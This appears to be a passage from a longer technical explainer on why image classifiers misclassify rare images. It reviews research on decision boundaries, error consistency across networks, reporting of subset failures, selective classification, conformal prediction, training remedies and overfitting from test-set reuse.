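A network trained mostly on cats with visible faces might likewise learn a decision surface that depends mainly on facial features. Coarse and fine detail are only a rough guide to this dependence, since no single level of detail corresponds to a face.

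### Lines between images

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, followed straight lines from one image to another. The points on a line between images x₁ and x₂ are

(1 − α)x₁ + αx₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, the image is an even blend of the two. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs as ships or planes, using 200 numbers that summarise each photograph instead of its pixels. Its accuracy was fairly low, at 84.05%.

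Most lines between two images began and ended far from the decision surface and crossed it at most once. Some crossed it several times, more often between test images than between training images. Of the lines between correctly classified ships, 89% stayed in the ship region and 11% passed through the plane region, so a blend of two ships can be classified as a plane. Still, chains of lines that stayed in the ship region connected every ship to every other. At least for this network, the ships form one connected region with dents in it, and a misclassified ship could lie in a dent rather than in a separate region of errors.

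Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also show two misclassified images, both much closer to the decision surface than the correctly classified images printed beside them. This fits the idea that misclassified images are only just on the wrong side of the surface, but two examples are too few to establish it.

Their results also show that a common shortcut underestimates the distance to the surface. It divides the score by its rate of change at the image, assuming that rate stays constant. For images within 0.01 of the surface, the estimate was about half the true distance. For images farther away, it was sometimes less than a twentieth. Moving in the same direction until the classifier's answer changed worked much better, giving distances only 6% too long on average, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid images first.

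### All 45 pairs of digits

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, generated images on the surface between two chosen classes. Their method, DeepDIG, would work like this for 0 and 6:

1. A small network redraws a 0 with as little change as possible so that the classifier answers 6.
2. Another redraws the result so that the classifier answers 0 again.
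3. The method blends the two drawings, repeatedly halving the gap between them, until the probabilities of 0 and 6 differ by less than 0.0001.

The blend of the two drawings still looks like the original digit because both drawings do. Blending two random training images instead gave messy mixtures of both digits.

Karimi and colleagues then drew straight lines between pairs of these borderline images and divided the number of times the classifier's answer changed along the lines by the number of points checked. They call this ratio the complexity of the surface. For the digits 1 and 2, it was 0.037 with a convolutional network, or between three and four changes per 100 points. It was 0.018 with a simpler, fully connected network, although that network was slightly less accurate.

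Karimi and colleagues measured the complexity of the convolutional network's decision surface for all 45 pairs of digits. For the digit 0, the surface was most complex against 9 and least complex against 5, so the surface between 0 and 6 falls somewhere in between. They suggest this is because 0 and 9 both contain a circle, while 5 does not. That can't be the whole reason, since a 6 has the same loop as a 9.

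They also propose using such comparisons to predict which classes a network will confuse. The results for zeros don't support this, because the network that Sikar and colleagues tested, though a different one, apparently never mistook a 0 for a 9. A decision surface can evidently wind a great deal in places where few real digits fall.

### Pixels and features

Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out where training puts the flat surface in feature space. If the training loss falls to zero, the last layer's weights after t steps of training are

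W(t) = Ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here Ŵ is the solution of a linear support-vector machine trained on the feature vectors, which places the surface as far as possible from the nearest training images on both sides. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while log t grows, so the direction of the weights approaches that of Ŵ, but very slowly. Halving the remainder's share of the total means doubling log t, for example by training for 100 million steps instead of 10,000.

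A support-vector machine's decision surface depends only on the training images nearest to it. If the result holds, a few atypical cats and dogs could determine the surface for all the others. Li and colleagues confirmed the surface's direction on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with feature vectors of only two numbers and without the usual techniques that keep weights small. In an ordinary network, the surface's position probably depends on more than a few images.

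The formula also shows why confidence is a poor measure of distance from the surface. As training continues, the weights keep growing even after the surface has stopped moving. In the two-feature example, the six at (2.0, 0.5) has a score of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.77. Tripling the weights and the offset raises the score to 3.6 and the confidence to 0.97, but the surface doesn't move and the six is still 0.48 away from it.

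A distance of 0.48 in feature space also doesn't correspond to any fixed distance in pixels. Suppose a pixel change of length 1 can never move the feature vector by more than 4. Then the six is at least 0.48 / 4 = 0.12 from the surface in pixels, but it could be much farther if the features barely respond to changes in that image. Two digits at the same distance from the surface in features can be at very different distances in pixels, and a digit that is closer than another in features can be farther in pixels. MARGIN works with neighbours in feature space, so even a perfect MARGIN ranking would give no information about the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured.

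Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how odd a photograph is. Covering a cat's face with a 40 × 40 patch in a 224 × 224 photograph changes 4,800 values. If each changes by 0.3, the total change has a length of about 21, much larger than the changes that fool an ordinary network, but people still see a cat. The direction of a change matters more than its length. *Adversarial Examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo with photographs of the same size. Changes of length 30 designed to fool adversarially trained networks also changed people's answers, while random changes of that length had no effect.

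### Do different networks fail on the same images?

When only one network misclassifies an odd photograph, the cause is probably specific to that network, but when many do, it is more likely to lie in the photograph, its label or the training data. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared networks image by image on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

Researchers trained variants of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect at a time, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or the order of the training images. The variants averaged 69% accuracy. Their error consistency κ, which Ollikka and colleagues later measured for objects in unusual poses, was around 0.7 regardless of what was varied. Changing the architecture affected it hardly more than tiny random variations introduced by the hardware.

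| | 13 variants of ResNet-18 | 13 independent networks of the same accuracy | 11 very different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 48.2% | 0.8% | 46.0% |
| All wrong | 14.3% | practically none | 11.5% |
| Mixed | 37.5% | 99.2% | 42.5% |

The middle column shows what we would expect if every image were equally hard and each network had a 69% chance of getting any image right (0.69¹³ ≈ 0.008). Meding and colleagues allowed one exception per image for the 11 models in the last column, which included a vision transformer, CLIP and a network trained on photographs with altered textures.

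They call the images that every network misclassifies "impossible" and say that label errors have only a minor influence on the pattern. This is doubtful, because the automatic list of suspicious labels they relied on misses many wrong ones, and most of the images that all of Guo's classifiers missed were mislabeled. These shared failures made up only 3.8% of the dataset, so many of the "impossible" images of 2021 were just too hard for the models of the time.

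When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which all networks agreed, κ dropped sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They take this as evidence that the networks have learned quite different decision surfaces, which the very easy and very hard images had hidden. But some of the drop is automatic. With only two networks, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. With 11 or 13 networks, the effect is weaker but still present.

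People can often tell which images are hard for networks. When shown one "trivial" and one "impossible" image, volunteers picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The causes of many shared failures must therefore be visible in the picture, unlike the tiny changes in adversarial examples.

### Five explanations

There are at least five reasons why a rare image might fall on the wrong side of the surface. They differ in what they predict:

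| Explanation | Confidence in the wrong answer | People | Other networks | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive evidence is missing | Low | Agree, if what remains is enough for them | Also fail, if they rely on the same part | Helps if the visible parts identify the class |
| Training included too few such images | Low or high | Agree | Also fail, if their data had the same gap | Helps if it includes such images |
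| The network relies on a misleading cue | High | Agree | Often give the same wrong answer, if trained on similar data | Helps only if it breaks the link between cue and class |
| No data constrain the surface there | Often high | Agree, if the image belongs to one of the classes | Give different answers | Helps if it covers that region |
| The classes overlap | Close to 0.5 | Disagree | Give different answers, or the same one with little confidence | Does not help |

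The confidence column is the least dependable, since longer training can raise confidence without moving the decision surface. More than one explanation can also apply to the same failure. For example, a cat seen from behind has no visible face and is probably rare in the training data.

#### Missing evidence

If hiding the face only removes evidence, the classifier's confidence should fall, as it did for the invented cat classifier. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison of eyes and feet supports the idea that networks rely heavily on parts of the face.

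But networks don't always become less certain when evidence disappears. Carter, Jain, Mueller and Gifford (2021) repeatedly covered parts of an image, keeping whatever the network needed for a confident answer. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's EECS department, reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 still gave confident answers with 95% of the image missing, even though people could make no sense of what was left. The search kept the most useful pixels, so a sofa arm that happens to block part of the view would rarely have the same effect. Even so, a confident error doesn't rule out a hidden face as part of the cause, because the remaining pixels may be enough to make the network confident of the wrong class.

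#### Too few examples

Feldman proposed in 2020 that image collections have a long tail of rare kinds of picture, and that a network can get these right only by memorising the few examples it has seen. Feldman and Zhang tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The idea is to compare networks trained with and without a particular image:

memorisation = P(correct on the image, trained with it) − P(correct on the image, trained without it)

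Suppose networks classify a photograph of a tabby from behind correctly 95% of the time when it is in their training set and 30% of the time when it isn't. The photograph's memorisation is then 0.65. If including it in training also raises accuracy on a test photograph of another cat, also seen from behind, from 40% to 60%, its influence on that test photograph is 0.20. Training new networks for every image would take far too long, so Feldman and Zhang developed estimates that they found to be nearly as accurate.

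"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" reports that networks memorise outliers and wrongly labelled images, but also training images that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. This is the best direct evidence that single examples can decide the answer for rare images. It also implies that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a network, will reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of image.

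Alcorn and colleagues' results on rotated objects also fit this explanation, since training on some 3D models barely helped networks recognize other models of the same classes. Adding training images of cats seen from behind would then mostly help with similar cats seen from behind. High agreement between Meding and colleagues' networks is also to be expected, since most of them had learned from the same collection of photographs.

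#### Misleading cues

A network may use something that usually goes with a class but isn't part of it. Carter and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet could make confident predictions from less than 10% of an image, in unimportant areas such as the border. Some classified traffic lights and street signs by particular backgrounds, edges or patterns of sky. MIT EECS points out that such cues are valid within the dataset. They also predict the class in the test images, so test accuracy can't reveal the problem.

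Reliance on texture is another possible explanation for the shared failures, although some recent transformers seem to rely on it less than older networks did. Meding and colleagues included a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on images with altered textures to depend less on texture, and still found a large set of images that almost every model got wrong. Texture alone is therefore unlikely to explain the shared failures.

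If a cue causes the error, different networks should give the same wrong answer, not just fail on the same image. Alcorn and colleagues found some agreement of this kind for rotated objects. Error consistency can't test for it because it records only whether each network was right. If one network labels a photograph of a tabby "Great Dane" and another labels it "sofa", they count as agreeing.

For a background cue to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the cue would have to appear with dogs more often than with cats in the training images. Lawns are a plausible example. The classifier might label a tabby on a lawn as a Great Dane even with the cat's face visible, and hiding the face would increase the lawn's influence on the label.

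#### Regions without data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network is almost always confident far from its training data. These networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If one multiplies an input x by a growing number t, each ReLU eventually stays on or off for good, and the whole network reduces to a straight-line formula. With two classes, the score might become

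s = 0.8t − 0.3

The confidence rises from 0.62 at t = 1 to 0.98 at t = 5 and 0.9995 at t = 10, though nothing in the training data supports this increase.

Photographs can't go that far, because no pixel can be brighter than 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. A network can still be very confident on strange images within that range, and Hein and colleagues developed a training method to reduce this confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability is provably higher than that of any other class far from the data. This class resembles the "neither" option that the two-feature classifier lacked when it called a 7 a 6.

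A cat with its back to the camera is a much less extreme case than a 7, because it has a cat's fur and outline and the training set contains many similar patches. If the decision surface near such cats were mostly arbitrary, networks with different random starting weights should often disagree about them. Meding and colleagues found the opposite for ImageNet's errors as a whole, but networks of similar design might also agree because they handle gaps in the training data the same way.

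The explanation works better for artificial images, such as the generated digits on which Vlaar's networks differed. *Adversarial Examples* also describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how little test accuracy can constrain the decision surface. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points. Yet along most of its axes, the learned surface was inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network would misclassify some points on both spheres, though random sampling almost never found them.

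#### Overlapping classes

Two classes truly overlap when the same picture could equally well show either, so no surface can separate them. Handwritten zeros and sixes sometimes overlap in this way. Full-length photographs of a tabby and a Great Dane don't, even if both animals face away. Only close-ups, heavy occlusion or very poor pictures could make the two animals hard for careful people to tell apart.

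The network's own uncertainty is weak evidence of overlap, because people often agreed on the digits that Wei and colleagues generated to confuse classifiers.

### What one gallery can't settle

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a tabby, taken from behind on a lawn, as "Great Dane". The hidden face may have removed evidence that the network needed. The training set may have included only three such views, or the network may have learned to associate lawns with dogs. The photograph may also be unlike any training image, which would make the answer more or less arbitrary. If ten people all call the animal a cat, overlap between the classes doesn't explain the error, but these four explanations are still possible.

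Any of these four causes could leave a cat isolated among dogs, so MARGIN's ranking doesn't distinguish them. A gallery with few ambiguous animals also doesn't show that overlap is rare, because the formula doesn't pick out regions where the classes mix evenly.

Further experiments are needed to separate the explanations. A second photograph of the same cat, still from behind but on a sofa, tests whether the lawn caused the error. If the network answers correctly when the cat turns its head towards the camera and nothing else changes, that suggests the hidden face was the cause. Training several networks from different random starting weights shows whether the answer is arbitrary. To test whether there were too few examples, one can add photographs of other cats seen from behind to the training set, retrain the network, and compare the result with that of adding the same number of ordinary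 cat photographs. Retraining takes minutes for two MNIST classes or for a small final layer on fixed features, though the latter tests only the final layer. Retraining a whole ImageNet network takes much longer.

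## Reporting the failures and acting on them

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test set has 950 ordinary photographs with an error rate of 1% and 50 atypical ones with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is

(950 × 1% + 50 × 20%) / 1,000 = (9.5 + 10) / 1,000 = 1.95%

More than half of the errors are on the atypical photographs, which make up 5% of the total. If the network got much worse and misclassified 40% of them, the overall error rate would still be 2.95%.

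Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The weak subsets were typically rare, badly labelled, hard to tell apart or affected by a misleading cue. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), reporting results for subsets separately is an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator.

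### What to report

The 20% is uncertain too, because it rests on 10 errors in 50 images. The Wilson interval gives a range of true error rates that are compatible with such a count:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%. With 100 errors in 500 images, it runs from about 17% to 24%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. It doesn't correct for wrong labels, and it means little if someone picked the images because a classifier had failed on them.

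A report on a weak subset should therefore state:

- the rule that defines the subset
- how many images it contains
- who decided which images meet the rule, and whether they had seen the network's answers
- the base rate, and the collection it refers to
- the error rate with its interval, next to the rate for all other images

A report of one such failure might read, "Neither eye is visible in 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen cat photographs (5%). Two people judged this separately, without seeing the network's answers, and settled three disagreements by discussion. The network misclassified 10 of the 50 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%) and about 1% of the rest."

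Judging the images is the laborious part. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes the standard practice as splitting results by whatever the dataset already records, such as a patient's age and sex. ImageNet doesn't record whether an animal's face is visible, so a person has to check the images.

### Refusing to answer

In selective classification, a classifier withholds its prediction when its confidence is low and leaves the image to a person. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier labels, and selective risk is its error rate on those images.

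Suppose rejecting the 30 images with the lowest confidence, out of the 1,000, removes 8 errors. That leaves 11.5 errors on 970 images, an error rate of about 1.2% at 97% coverage. The remaining errors all have confidence above the threshold, so the user gets no warning about them.

Refusing 30 images at random would have removed fewer than one error on average, while a perfect ordering would have put every error among the 30. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from the perfect ordering the selective classification gap. Here it is 1.2 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains, in a summary of their work, that rescaling the confidences can't reduce the gap because the images stay in the same order, so the same 30 are refused.

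The error rate on atypical images may not fall even when the overall rate does. Suppose 12 of the 30 refused images are atypical, which leaves 38 atypical images that the classifier still answers. If 6 of the 12 were errors, it gets 4 of the 38 wrong, or 11%. If only 2 were errors, it gets 8 wrong, or 21%, which is slightly worse than before. The overall error rate is 1.2% in both cases.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in real data. They used five datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading cue, and tracked the group of images or texts with the lowest accuracy. Refusing more often raised average accuracy on all five. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, refusing more often lowered accuracy for the worst group. On a dataset of sentence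 pairs, refusing half the pairs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. If a network has learned to associate lawns with dogs, refusal would probably do little for cats on lawns, because the network would be confidently wrong about them.

Even on ordinary images, refusal discards many correct answers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that misclassified 7.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 5%, the network answered 84.82% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. By these figures, about two thirds of the withheld answers were correct, and about 174 of the 708 errors remained among the answers given.

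The observed error rate of 2.05% is far below 5% because Gogulapati set the threshold using a cautious upper bound on the error rate, not the observed rate. A low upper bound is hard to obtain for rare subsets. Even if a network made no errors on 50 atypical images, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate would be 5.8%, which is too high to certify a 5% error rate.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested refusal on ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with harder ones, from ImageNet-A in one test and ObjectNet in another. ObjectNet shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. The table gives their results for a version of CLIP. A score of 0 means a perfect ordering at every level of coverage, and 1 means no better than refusing at random.

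| What decides the refusal | ImageNet alone | With ImageNet-A | With ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.542 | 0.179 | 0.268 |
| Distance to the nearest training images, in features | 0.643 | 0.219 | 0.390 |
| Lead of the top class score over the second | 0.246 | 0.108 | 0.214 |
| That lead, combined with distances to correctly and wrongly classified training images | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.186 |

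The columns can't be compared with one another because the datasets cover different classes. Within each column, the top class's lead over the second class performs better than confidence. With only two classes, both measures would rank images in the same order, so replacing confidence with the lead would not help a classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs.

Plain distance in feature space is the weakest signal in the table, and Gogulapati also found a simple distance score worse than confidence. Heng and Soh make distance useful by comparing an image's distance to training images the network gets right with its distance to those it gets wrong. But their scores average over easy and hard photographs, so they don't show how many confident errors remain on the hard ones.

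### Returning more than one class

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes, such as {cat, dog}. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, describe several versions. The simplest works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Take 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training. Give each a score of 1 minus the network's probability for the true class, so that bad mistakes score close to 1.
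2. Choose a target, such as 99%. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For each new photograph, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The method returns {cat, dog} for a photograph to which the network gives probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and {cat} for one with 0.96 for cat. If the network gives a photograph of a cat 0.96 for dog, the method returns {dog}, so confident errors remain here too. In this example, the method isn't much use unless the target is higher than the network's accuracy. With a 90% target, it would never return two classes for a network that is right 98% of the time.

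The guarantee is that the set contains the true class at least 99% of the time, provided the new photographs come from the same source as the 999. This is an average over all photographs. If the sets contain the true class for 946 of the 950 ordinary photographs and 44 of the 50 atypical ones, the total is 990 out of 1,000 and the target is met. Yet the sets miss the true class for 12% of the atypical photographs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar illustration, in which a 90% target allows 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for the 5% of patients who are black. ("Coverage" here means how often the set contains the true class.)

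Fillioux and colleagues measured such differences between ImageNet classes. With a 90% target, average coverage was 90%, but coverage for the worst class was 41% to 56%. Some of that shortfall is chance, since the worst of 1,000 small classes will always have low coverage. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same things, average coverage ranged from 74% to 93%, so even the average can fall below the target when the images change.

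One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this method guarantees the target for every group, provided the groups don't overlap. But someone has to name the groups in advance and recognise which one a new photograph belongs to. Each group also needs enough examples. A 99% target for atypical photographs requires at least 99 of them, and with only 50 the method would have to return {cat, dog} every time. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports that some researchers instead form groups by low confidence or by a computed measure of atypicality, which a program can do without a person looking at each image.

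### Changing the training

Refusing to answer or giving a set of answers does not change the network. Reducing its errors requires changing the training, and the right change depends on the cause. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes subsets on which a classifier does poorly because they are rare in the training data from those that are inherently hard. Giving rare examples more weight can fix only the first kind.

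#### Real and generated photographs

If training examples are scarce, the obvious remedy is to collect more real photographs of the rare view. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but real photographs do train classifiers better than generated ones. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 73.0% after training on real images, 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), the best of 13 generators tested, and 9.9% with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

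Newer generators follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures, but when prompted with only a class name, they produce a narrow range of images with unrealistic fine texture. Detailed captions helped. Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced all the real photographs with generated ones, which is a harsher test than adding a few hundred generated cats seen from behind. They also cite work by Scott Geng and others (2024), which found that real images retrieved from a generator's training data were more useful than the generator's output. Searching a large photo collection for cats seen from behind is therefore probably a better first step than generating them.

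*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) generates variants only of the training images that a network learns slowly. On ImageNet, these images made up about 65% of the dataset, so the method does not target rare images in particular.

#### Masking patches

Random erasing covers a random rectangle in about half of the training images, so the network learns not to depend on any one part. Cutout is similar but covers a patch in every image. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that when half of the image was covered, the error rate was 56.36% for a network trained with random erasing and 75.04% for one trained without it. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, random erasing lowered the error rate from 5.17% to 4.31%.

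The gain was modest on natural images and large on artificial covers similar to those used in training. These results don't show that the network is better at recognizing a cat behind a sofa arm. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) likewise describes Cutout as generally raising accuracy without ensuring robustness.

#### New viewpoints and larger pretraining

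In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) further trained seven CLIP-type models on 4.6 million images of objects from many angles, some rendered from 3D models and others taken from real videos. They then tested the models on rendered objects and on real photographs of objects in unusual poses. Their results also let us compare the original CLIP with MetaCLIP, a later version with more extensive training data, at three model sizes.

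| Change | Rendered objects | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new viewpoints, average of seven models | +16.1 points | +4.9 points |
| Largest gain on real photographs | +17.5 points | +8.4 points |
| Only loss on real photographs | +9.0 points | −1.9 points |
| MetaCLIP instead of the original CLIP, average of three sizes | +15.6 points | +2.7 points |

On average, training on new viewpoints helped models less than a third as much on real photographs as on the rendered test. That test came from the same earlier project as some of the training pictures, which may have inflated the gain on it. Ruan and colleagues also trained the models on ImageNet's training photographs, so the new viewpoints may not account for all of the improvement. Still, six of the seven models improved on real photographs. The training also lowered one model's score on ImageNet-R by 14 points.

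MetaCLIP improves accuracy on average, but not for every model size. On real photographs, the largest model improved from 47.9% to 58.9%, but the middle one fell from 53.4% to 48.9%. Abbas and Deny's tests are stronger evidence for pretraining on more data, because four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy on video frames of everyday objects.

Trying a newer pretrained model usually takes the least work, since it requires no new photographs. If that model still fails on the subset, adding real examples makes more sense than masking or rendering.

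### Why the same gallery stops working as a test

After any of these changes, the new network can be tested on the same 50 atypical photographs, but this works only once or twice. If someone tries 20 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of 20% on such photographs and with independent errors, the best version will typically make only about 5 errors on the 50 photographs. The error rate will seem to have halved even though no version is better than the others.

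*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the general problem adaptive overfitting, where each result influences the next design, so the test set gradually becomes part of training. The effect has been small in large benchmarks. Yadav and Bottou concluded from their reconstructed MNIST digits that the problem is real but "far less severe than feared", and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes similar findings for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

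A gallery of cats and dogs has less protection against overfitting because it is hundreds of times smaller than those test sets and has only two classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) identifies a large number of classes as one of the things that limit overfitting.

The gallery stops being a valid test as soon as a classifier is trained on it. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on unusual poses, the problem seemed almost solved, but tests on other objects showed that it remained.

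A fresh sample avoids this. The developers keep the written rule for the subset and draw new photographs at random from the same source. Someone who hasn't seen either network's answers then picks out the photographs that meet the rule. If 5% of photographs meet it, finding 50 takes about 1,000 photographs. The developers can then use the old gallery during development and leave the new one unused until the network is finished.

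Running the old and new networks on the same fresh photographs gives a more precise comparison, but 50 photographs may still be too few. Suppose the new network corrects 5 of the old one's 10 errors and makes 1 new error, for a total of 6 errors. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would still occur about 22% of the time.
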